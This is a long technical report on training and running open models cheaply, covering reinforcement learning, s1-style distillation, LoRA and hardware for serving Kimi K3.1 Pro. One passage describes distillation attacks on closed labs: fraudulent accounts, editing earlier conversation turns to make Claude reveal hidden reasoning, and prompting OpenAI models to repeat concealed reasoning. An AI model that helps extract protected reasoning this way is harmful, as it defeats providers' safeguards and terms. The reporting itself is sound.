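### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

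Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, released in late 2025, on 512 H200s in one conventional cluster with fast links. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and is built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The team fine-tuned that model on example answers, many from a DeepSeek model, and then used reinforcement learning.

INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's finished version of the same base model on every test the team reported. It scored 90.8% against 84.6% on AIME 2024, and 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench. Its lead on GPQA was narrower, at 74.4% to 73.3%. These comparisons can't show how much of the lead came from reinforcement learning and how much from the fine-tuning before it.

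Slow links alone would not have ruled out a scattered run for INTELLECT-3. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take up 212 GB, which would have taken about 48 minutes to download at INTELLECT-2's speed. That is about two training steps, well within the limit of eight. But using one cluster made everything else easier. The fine-tuning stage used all 512 GPUs for a single job, and the team didn't have to check strangers' work. The team also needed more than 4,000 sandboxes (isolated environments where the model's programs can run safely) at once.

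The cluster was in use for two months, including experiments, which comes to about 740,000 GPU-hours. That would cost $4.8 million at late November's H200 rate of $6.53 an hour, and about $150,000 at $0.20 an hour. In a glut, a company that could rent such a cluster cheaply would have even less reason to recruit strangers.

### Larger runs in 2026

No later run with published figures appears to have used strangers' GPUs on a larger scale than INTELLECT-2. The largest model in ECHO-2's experiments also had 32 billion parameters, although ECHO-2 matched the rewards of strong alternatives at a lower cost.

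Companies spread this work over several sites that they own or rent. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its production model across three GPU regions and four CPU regions. This is probably a better guide than INTELLECT-2 to how companies would use a glut of computing power. A company could keep its trainer in one good cluster and rent leftover servers elsewhere to generate the model's attempts at training tasks. If it trusted the providers, it would not need to guard against cheating.

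The largest published jobs are far bigger. The AI company Reflection trained its model Beam on 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, according to technews's *Reflectionが5010億パラメータの開放モデル「Beam」を出した理由* (2026), and the model generated more than 100 million attempts. The run used about 7 million GPU-hours, nearly five times what Marin needed to pretrain its 535B model. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a 3-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Scattered GPUs can generate the attempts in such jobs, but somebody still has to supply millions of GPU-hours.

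### What a small company gained

Ultramarine 1 Flash shows what a small company can achieve by training an open model for particular kinds of work. Paper Instruments, which makes AI tools for office work, released it in October 2026. The company started from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, whose model page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists it under the permissive MIT licence. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active.

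Most office work has no single right answer that a program can check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) explains how the company generated tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, each with its own list of criteria. A grader decides whether the model's work meets each criterion, and the results add up to a score. One criterion required a memo to separate what a board could approve immediately from what its lawyers still had to clear. The grader would have rejected good answers if the criterion had required an exact phrase, and accepted incomplete ones if it had asked for "a useful forecast update".

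The company tested the model itself. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash*, the product page, gives these scores, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for comparison:

| Test | GLM-5.3 Flash | Ultramarine | Gain | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 | 57.4 |
| PI Knowledge Work (the company's own test) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 | 57.8 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 | 49.2 |
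| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 | 46.2 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 | 52.9 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 | 63.6 |

The average gain is 4.1 points, but the biggest gain is on the company's own test. Without it, the average is 3.4. The company also measured the cost per task on that test, with every model at its highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
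|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 52.0 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58.3 | $0.11 |
| Ultramarine 1 Flash | 59.3 | $0.13 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.4 | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.9 | $6.96 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | $8.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.5 | $8.64 |

Paper Instruments advertises Ultramarine as 60 times cheaper than Fable 5. Almost all of that saving comes from the starting model, which was free to download and even cheaper to run than Ultramarine. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, scored one point lower than Ultramarine and cost slightly less per task. Training therefore gave the company a better model than it could download, but the improvement left it barely ahead of a model its customers could already rent.

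FireFlash started from the same model and shows how little hardware such training can take. It used 64 B300 GPUs for less than five days, half to generate attempts at tasks and half to update the weights. That is at most 7,700 GPU-hours, or about $85,000 at $11 per GPU-hour. The trained model solved 46.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long jobs on a computer's command line, matching Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol at less than a thirtieth of Fable 5's cost per task. Better software around the model added 4.4 points of the improvement before any training.

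Many organisations can already afford that price, so a glut would matter less here than for pretraining. The memory requirement is harder to avoid. FireFlash's team trained all 320 billion language parameters, which takes about 5,100 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. That would fill 64 H100s before counting intermediate results. Those GPUs also need fast links.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

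Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The difference shows up when a model can try a problem many times. If it solves the problem in a share *p* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes it six times as likely to succeed on the first try. But someone who could recognise the right answer could already have got it from the old model. A new ability would mean solving problems that the old model failed to solve even after hundreds or thousands of attempts.

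The training method supports the reliability view, because when answers are graded only as right or wrong, a model learns nothing from a task it never solves. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards barely rose until they removed the easiest and hardest problems, keeping those the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. FireFlash's team kept only tasks with an initial success rate of 15% to 85%. Both teams therefore trained on problems that a model could already sometimes solve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also found that gains follow an S-shaped curve, which flattens towards a ceiling as compute grows.

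Longer training runs provide evidence on the other side. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Up RL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can unlock more diverse reasoning. A summary of the paper reports that their model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, improved substantially after training on 136,000 samples from varied fields. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes steady gains over a long run, with each further improvement requiring a constant multiple of the compute. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when its training ended.

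Rising scores don't settle the dispute, because a model can also score higher just by becoming more reliable. A clear test would be to give the old and new models hundreds of attempts at the same hard problems. Long training could plausibly take a model beyond its starting abilities. As it masters easier problems, it may occasionally solve harder ones and then learn from those. INTELLECT-3's software was designed for this, and moved problems between difficulty levels as the model improved.

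For long jobs, reliability can matter as much as a new ability. If every step has to succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time. Short training runs like FireFlash's could therefore make a model much more useful even if they added no new abilities.

Cheap GPUs would help most with problems that a model rarely solves. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about that many, on average, to find one solution to learn from, and scattered machines can generate all of them. But the checker has to judge those attempts correctly. When FireFlash's team examined tasks that the model had never solved, nearly half were faulty, with errors in the question or tests that rejected correct answers. More computing power would only have produced more failed attempts at the faulty tasks.

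## s1 and its successors: fine-tuning and distillation on a few servers

A buyer with one or two servers can change a model's behaviour by training it on a small set of good examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at greater length with just 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. The training took 26 minutes on two servers with 16 H100s in total.

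### How s1 worked

The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly maths problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. It then cut the collection down in three stages:

1. It removed failed requests and badly formatted texts, which left 51,581 questions.
2. It removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496.
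3. It sorted these by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favouring questions with long solutions.

An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the final 1,000 solutions correct. The team kept the wrong ones because it wanted the student model to learn to reason rather than memorise answers.

The 1,000 examples contained 4.7 million tokens, and training made five passes over them. By the six-FLOP rule, that took 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 270,000 times less than the pretraining of Marin's 32B model.

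The team also made the finished model think for longer. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait". The model then carried on and often corrected a mistake. The benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and too many could send the model into a loop.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
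| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | None added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with "Wait" | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

s1 beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, at competition maths but stayed far behind it on GPQA's advanced science questions. Its lead on AIME amounts to about four problems out of 30.

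Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the starting model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated its ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the result. In one of the team's tests, the starting model could not match s1 even when it answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted. This does not rule out the explanation, because a correct answer that a model finds only occasionally loses such a vote. If the explanation is right, the base model limits how well the method can work.

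### What mattered in the examples

The team repeated the training with other sets of examples to see which parts of the selection mattered:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects, of any difficulty | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

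Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 H100-hours, compared with 7 for the selected 1,000, and produced a model that did about as well. Someone with cheap GPUs could therefore skip much of the careful selection, but would still have to get 59,000 solutions from the teacher model.

Cutting the training examples short to save memory made the model worse. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 74% of the examples lost their endings. The model then scored 30% on AIME instead of 50% and generated about three times as many tokens per problem, probably because too few of the solutions it was trained on reached an answer.

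Using a better teacher model improved the results. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's solutions with ones that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote for the same 1,000 questions. The new version, s1.1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, up from 26.7%.

### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek had used R1 in the same way on a much larger scale to make six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1 generated long solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them.

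DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. If they were as long as s1's, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 1,100 H100-hours, or six days on one eight-GPU server. Training on far more data clearly improved on s1's results, but the size of the gain is uncertain. DeepSeek reported an AIME 2024 score of 72.6% for its 32B student, while a later table by Muennighoff and colleagues lists 58.3%.

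DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model averaged 71.55% across the benchmarks and the reinforcement-learning model 58.45%, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). Mistral found a much smaller difference with a 24-billion-parameter model, 60.71% to 58.91%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that small models struggle to discover good strategies on their own but can imitate those of a larger model. That fits the finding that a model learns nothing during reinforcement learning from problems it never solves.

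### Results in 2026

s1 and the R1 students were early demonstrations, and small models have since become far more capable. In August 2026, Ornith (2026) released a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, that solved 79.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, solved 52.0%. Ornith's model improved largely by reinforcement learning on tasks it had generated itself, so its score can't be credited to distillation.

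An experiment by Anthropic is a closer successor to s1. Its student model learned from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and solved 80.4% of the same test, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The two students may differ greatly in size, but distillation can now teach long programming tasks in addition to competition maths.

The best adapted models need much more than a few servers. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes further reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. This training raised the model's score on Cognition's own coding test, FrontierCode, from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, but SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, compared with Fable's 55.8%. Training every weight of a model that size takes about 45,000 GB of memory, or 560 H100s.

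### How LoRA saves memory

Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bytes per parameter, takes 1,120 GB of memory, so it needs at least two servers of eight H100s each. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

A layer's weights form a matrix, *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*:

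W(new) = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank, *r*, limits how complicated the change can be, and α is a fixed number that scales the change. The two thin matrices, together called an adapter, have *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers to train, whereas *W* has *d* × *k*. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, its adapter has 16 × 16,384, or about 262,000, which is 256 times fewer.

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices each. The rows and columns of the seven matrices add up to 161,792, so rank-16 adapters for the whole model have 161,792 × 16 × 80, or 207 million, parameters. That is 0.3% of the total. Only these need the full 16 bytes:

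| Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit frozen weights | LoRA, 4-bit frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | None | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Trained parameters | 1,120 GB | 3.3 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Total before intermediate results | 1,120 GB | 143 GB | 38 GB |
| H100s to hold it | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits loses some precision. LoRA also does little to shrink the intermediate results, so training on long reasoning texts can still require extra GPUs.

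LoRA takes less arithmetic too. Training usually takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, including 2 to calculate how to change the weights. Frozen weights don't need that step, which leaves 4 FLOP, or 67% of the usual amount. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same figure.

Slow links are less of a problem for adapters because their gradients are small. At 2 bytes each, the gradients come to 0.4 GB, which takes about a minute to upload from a typical home, compared with about five hours for the full model's gradients. Every participant would still need enough memory for the frozen model.

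### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested in 2025 whether these savings reduce quality. It found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning across much of post-training, but only with suitable settings. A reader's notes on the tests, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, give the main conditions:

- LoRA works well on small and medium-sized datasets, but a large one can contain more than the adapters are able to store.
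- It also suits reinforcement learning, because a score of right or wrong gives the model little information to store.
- The adapters should cover the feedforward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, as well as the attention layers.
- The best learning rate is about ten times that for full fine-tuning.
- Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank doesn't solve this.

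Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI computing services, found a similar limit when it trained models to write clinical notes. With 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, adapters of rank 8 or more matched full fine-tuning, while adapters of rank 1 and 4 did worse. That dataset had nearly 40 times as many tokens as s1's.

Other evidence is less favourable to LoRA. A 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, cited in Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT*, found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on code and maths but preserved more of the model's original abilities. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change a model's weights in very different ways. Two models with the same score on one task may therefore behave differently on others. A small owner could reasonably start with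 LoRA and rent a larger cluster only if tests on the actual task showed a shortfall.

Freezing a model's parameters could save a lot of memory in reinforcement learning. The language parameters of FireFlash's starting model take 640 GB when frozen at 2 bytes each, compared with about 5,100 GB for the full training FireFlash's team did.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation originally meant training a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible output. The term now also covers training on a teacher's answers or reasoning, according to LawAI, a think tank on AI law.

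**Distillation on the teacher's text** is ordinary fine-tuning. Training raises the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's solutions. The two models never have to run at the same time, and s1's whole dataset would fit in a file of about 20 MB. But the student trains only on the teacher's texts, so when it generates its own solution, an early mistake can lead it into situations that none of the examples covered.

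**Distillation on the student's own attempts** addresses this weakness. The student writes a solution, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In a common version, each token gets a penalty:

Penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If the two probabilities match, the penalty is zero. Training lowers the average penalty, which brings the student closer to the teacher. A 10,000-token attempt produces 10,000 of these penalties, while simple reinforcement learning produces a single score. However, the teacher has to be available throughout training, and its owner has to reveal the probabilities, which usually means running an open-weight teacher on the buyer's own GPUs.

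Researchers at Microsoft found a way to distil a model without access to its probabilities. A third model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student gets a higher reward when its answers resemble the teacher's. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* describes using this method to distil OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight H200s.

### Leading labs restrict access to their models

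None of these methods works without a strong teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a student's abilities depend partly on how much compute and how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can obtain. A glut of computing power would relieve only the shortage of compute.

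In 2026 the leading American labs made their models' outputs harder to use for distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described people manipulating its models into repeating their hidden reasoning. Both companies' terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

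The labs mainly protect the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Anthropic encrypts it, but users found they could make Claude print it by editing earlier parts of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, accounts created since 31 August cannot make such edits with several recent models, and the newest models block them for every account. 许 reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for blocked requests.

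Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its measures cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Attackers may find methods that these tests did not include.

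Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. In Anthropic's experiment, a student model trained on only summaries of Claude's reasoning solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.4% for one trained on the full reasoning. Even so, the restrictions seem to have slowed some developers. Z.ai's next flagship model was behind schedule in November partly because of them, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

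Sources disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the developers' work told the same reporters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

The labs have a commercial interest in stopping imitators, but they also argue that student models can gain dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safety training.

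A buyer can avoid the restrictions by using an open-weight teacher. R1 was a better teacher for s1.1 than Gemini had been for s1, and nobody can cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models lag a few months behind the closed ones, so their students would start from slightly older abilities. Cheap GPUs would help buyers run a large teacher, which needs far more memory than a small student. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes 671 GB, slightly more than a server of eight H100s holds.

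### What cheaper chips would change

The computing for these jobs was already cheap. The table uses the same illustrative rents as before, $2 and $0.20 per H100-hour, and covers only the training of a 32-billion-parameter student:

| Job | H100-hours | At $2 | At $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 examples | 7 | $14 | $1.40 |
| s1's full collection, 59,000 examples | 394 | $788 | $79 |
| 800,000 examples of the same length, one pass | About 1,100 | About $2,200 | About $220 |

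An engineer who earns $300,000 a year costs about $150 an hour, so a training run like s1's costs less than six minutes of their time. Choosing the questions, getting the teacher's solutions and testing the result would all cost more. A 90% fall in computing rents would save $12.60 on the training, which probably wouldn't affect whether anyone attempts it.

A glut of computing power would mainly let people do more and larger fine-tuning runs. A budget of $10,000 pays for about 700 runs like s1's at $2 an hour, or 7,000 at $0.20. People could try different teacher models, training examples and settings, as Marin did with more than 100 versions of Snowball. Universities could repeat each experiment several times, which would make small differences in results easier to interpret.

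More attempts help only if the developer can recognise the best result. If a developer tested 700 versions of a model on 30 problems, some would score well by luck. A hospital that wanted a model to write clinical notes would need many realistic test cases and staff who could judge the answers, which cheaper GPUs would not provide.

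## Running a trillion-parameter open model on secondhand GPUs

A buyer can also skip training and run the best model that is free to download. At the start of December 2026, the best such model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Mistral Large 4, so most secondhand machines have far too little memory for it.

### The strongest open model of late 2026

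*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on a long-term index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier.

The gap may be wider on unfamiliar questions. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its separate Intelligence Index so that private tests make up most of it. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and K3.1 Pro at 46.

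K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its parameters for each token and can handle about a million tokens at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3, the company's July model, with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's model card for the earlier model, *Kimi K3*, therefore gives most of the details needed to plan the hardware.

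K3.1 Pro has its own licence, which a company should read before selling a service based on the model. An earlier Moonshot licence, for Kimi K2, added one condition to the permissive MIT licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

### Weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits

The memory for a model's weights is simple to calculate:

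Memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The table applies this to three open models and gives the number of servers with eight 80 GB cards (640 GB per server) needed to hold the weights alone. GLM-5.3 is the larger sibling of the model that FireFlash and Ultramarine started from.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 743 billion parameters | 1,486 GB, 3 servers | 743 GB, 2 servers | 372 GB, 1 server |
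| Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion | 2,000 GB, 4 servers | 1,000 GB, 2 servers | 500 GB, 1 server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB, 9 servers | 2,800 GB, 5 servers | 1,400 GB, 3 servers |

Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization. Moonshot released K3 in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and K3.1 Pro probably uses the same one. Hugging Face labels the K3.1 Pro files "8-bit", but it also gives that label to some other 4-bit models because their files pack two numbers into each byte.

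An MXFP4 number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that multiplies them all. With a scale of 1/64, for example, a weight of 0.040 rounds to 3/64, or about 0.047. The shared scale takes 8 bits, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per number.

Such coarse rounding can damage a model that wasn't trained with it. Moonshot therefore applied the rounding during K3's training, from fine-tuning onwards, so that the model would adapt to it. Expanding the finished weights to 16 bits would take almost four times the memory without improving accuracy.

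Willison gives the size of the K3 download as 1,560 GB, more than the simple formula predicts. Each of the model's 92 layers has 896 experts of about 33 million parameters, for a total of 2.72 trillion. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the experts take up 1,446 GB. The other 55 billion or so parameters would take up 111 GB at 16 bits each, bringing the total to 1,557 GB. Moonshot therefore seems to have compressed only the experts, which affects the model's speed as well as its size.

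### Memory for long texts and many users

A server also needs memory for the text that its users are working on. For each token, a standard attention layer stores a key, which later tokens use to judge its relevance, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. Keeping these in a cache saves the GPUs from recomputing them for every new token. The cache takes up:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens × users

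Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, its key-value cache takes about 0.5 MB per token. A hundred users with 100,000 tokens each would need about 5,200 GB of cache, more than six times the size of the model itself at 16 bits.

K3 needs much less. Only 24 of its 93 layers store something for every token, and they compress the key and value into one shorter list. If that list has 576 numbers, as in DeepSeek-V3, the cache is 24 × 576 × 2 bytes, or about 28 kilobytes per token. The same hundred users would need about 280 GB. The other 69 layers keep a summary for each user, probably a few hundred megabytes, that doesn't grow with the text.

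According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro also replaces some full attention layers with sparse ones, which use only part of the earlier text. This reduces the computation needed for long texts, though not necessarily the memory.

### How fast one user can get an answer

When a model writes for one user, reading the active weights takes far longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

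Tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

K3's 104 billion active parameters would be only 52 GB at 4 bits each. But if Moonshot left the non-expert parameters at 16 bits, the total is 137 GB. The 16 experts that a token uses in each layer make up about 26 GB of that, and the parameters that every token uses make up the other 111 GB.

An experiment from November 2025 supports this way of counting. Willison (2025) quotes Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's machine-learning software, who ran Kimi K2 Thinking on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. The model has a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active, and generated about 15 tokens per second. Each computer held half the layers, so only one was working on the user's token at any moment, reading from memory at 819 GB per second. Counting every active parameter at 4 bits gives a limit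 of about 50 tokens per second. Counting the non-expert parameters at 16 bits instead gives about 25, much closer to the measured 15.

The next table lists Nvidia's specifications for the chips a bust might put on the secondhand market. Link speed is how fast one GPU can send data to the others in its server or rack.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Fast arithmetic in hardware |
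|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s | 150 GB/s | 16-bit |
| A100 | 40 or 80 GB | Up to 2,039 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 16-bit; 8- and 4-bit whole numbers |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 16-bit; 8-bit |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 16-bit; 8-bit |
| B200 | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 16-bit; 8-bit; 4-bit |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 16-bit; 8-bit; 4-bit |
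| GB200 rack of 72 | About 13,400 GB | 576,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s per GPU | As for the B200 |

Assuming K3.1 Pro's files are the same size as K3's, these figures give the following machines for running it. If the model is split across several servers, each holds some of the layers and they process each token in turn, so one user gets the memory bandwidth of only one server.

| Eight-GPU server | Servers needed | Memory left over | Upper limit for one user |
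|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 13 | 104 GB | 50 tokens per second |
| A100, 80 GB | 3 | 360 GB | 120 |
| H100 | 3 | 360 GB | 200 |
| H200 | 2 | 696 GB | 280 |
| B200 | 2 | 1,512 GB | 470 |
| B300 | 1 | 744 GB | 470 |

Eight B200s fall 24 GB short of holding the model. Dell's version of the K3 model card lists one compatible Dell server, which uses B300s. A GB200 rack could hold eight copies of the model.

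Real speeds are lower, especially on the newest chips. The GPUs in a server have to combine their partial results about twice per layer, or nearly 190 times per token. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add about 2 milliseconds per token. This would cut the H100 limit from 200 tokens per second to about 140, and the B200 limit from 470 to about 250. Some systems partly avoid this delay by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Despite the delay, three servers of A100s should generate text faster than most people can read.

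### Why one user wastes the machine

Serving many users with one reading of the weights works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If tokens choose their experts at random, the share of K3's experts that a batch of *n* tokens uses in each layer is:

1 − (1 − 16/896)^*n*

| Users in a batch | Experts used | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token |
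|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 | 13% | 305 GB | 38 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 512 | Nearly all | 1,557 GB | 3 GB |

With 64 users, generating each token requires reading an eighth as much data as with one user. On three A100 servers, each working on a different batch of 64, the limit would be about 2,800 tokens per second across all 192 users. The cache for their text would have to fit in the 360 GB of spare memory, which allows each user at most about 50,000 tokens. The size of the cache therefore limits how many people can share the servers, and so how cheaply they run.

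### A 4-bit model on chips without 4-bit arithmetic

An A100 has no hardware for MXFP4, but it can still run a model stored in that format. The weights stay in 4 bits in the GPU's memory, and software converts each one to 16 bits inside the chip just before multiplying. The model therefore takes up no more memory than on a newer chip, and the GPU reads no more data. The intermediate results use 16 bits instead of the 8 in Moonshot's format, so accuracy should not suffer.

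The disadvantage of older GPUs is slower arithmetic. An A100 does at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, whereas a B300 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations, roughly 14 times as many. The difference matters when the model processes a long prompt, because the chip handles thousands of tokens together and uses each weight many times. It hardly affects generating text for a few users, since the arithmetic units are then mostly idle. An H100 falls between the two chips. It has no 4-bit arithmetic, but suitable software can expand 4-bit weights to 8 bits and use the chip's fast 8-bit units.

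Nvidia's newest chips also support the company's own 4-bit format, which uses blocks of 16 numbers and a more precise scale. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) is a version of K3 in that format. Older chips would have to convert this version too, so their owners would gain little by choosing it.

The V100's number format and software support are more serious problems. Its 16-bit format can't represent numbers above 65,504, and a model designed for newer chips, which offer a 16-bit format with a far wider range, may produce larger ones. Nvidia also dropped the V100 from new versions of its main programming software in 2025. K3 uses a new kind of attention that needs specially written code, and Moonshot tested the model on the H200 and other makers' chips, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Someone with a hundred V100s would probably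 have to write or adapt much of this code, which could easily cost more than the cards.

### Making do with less GPU memory

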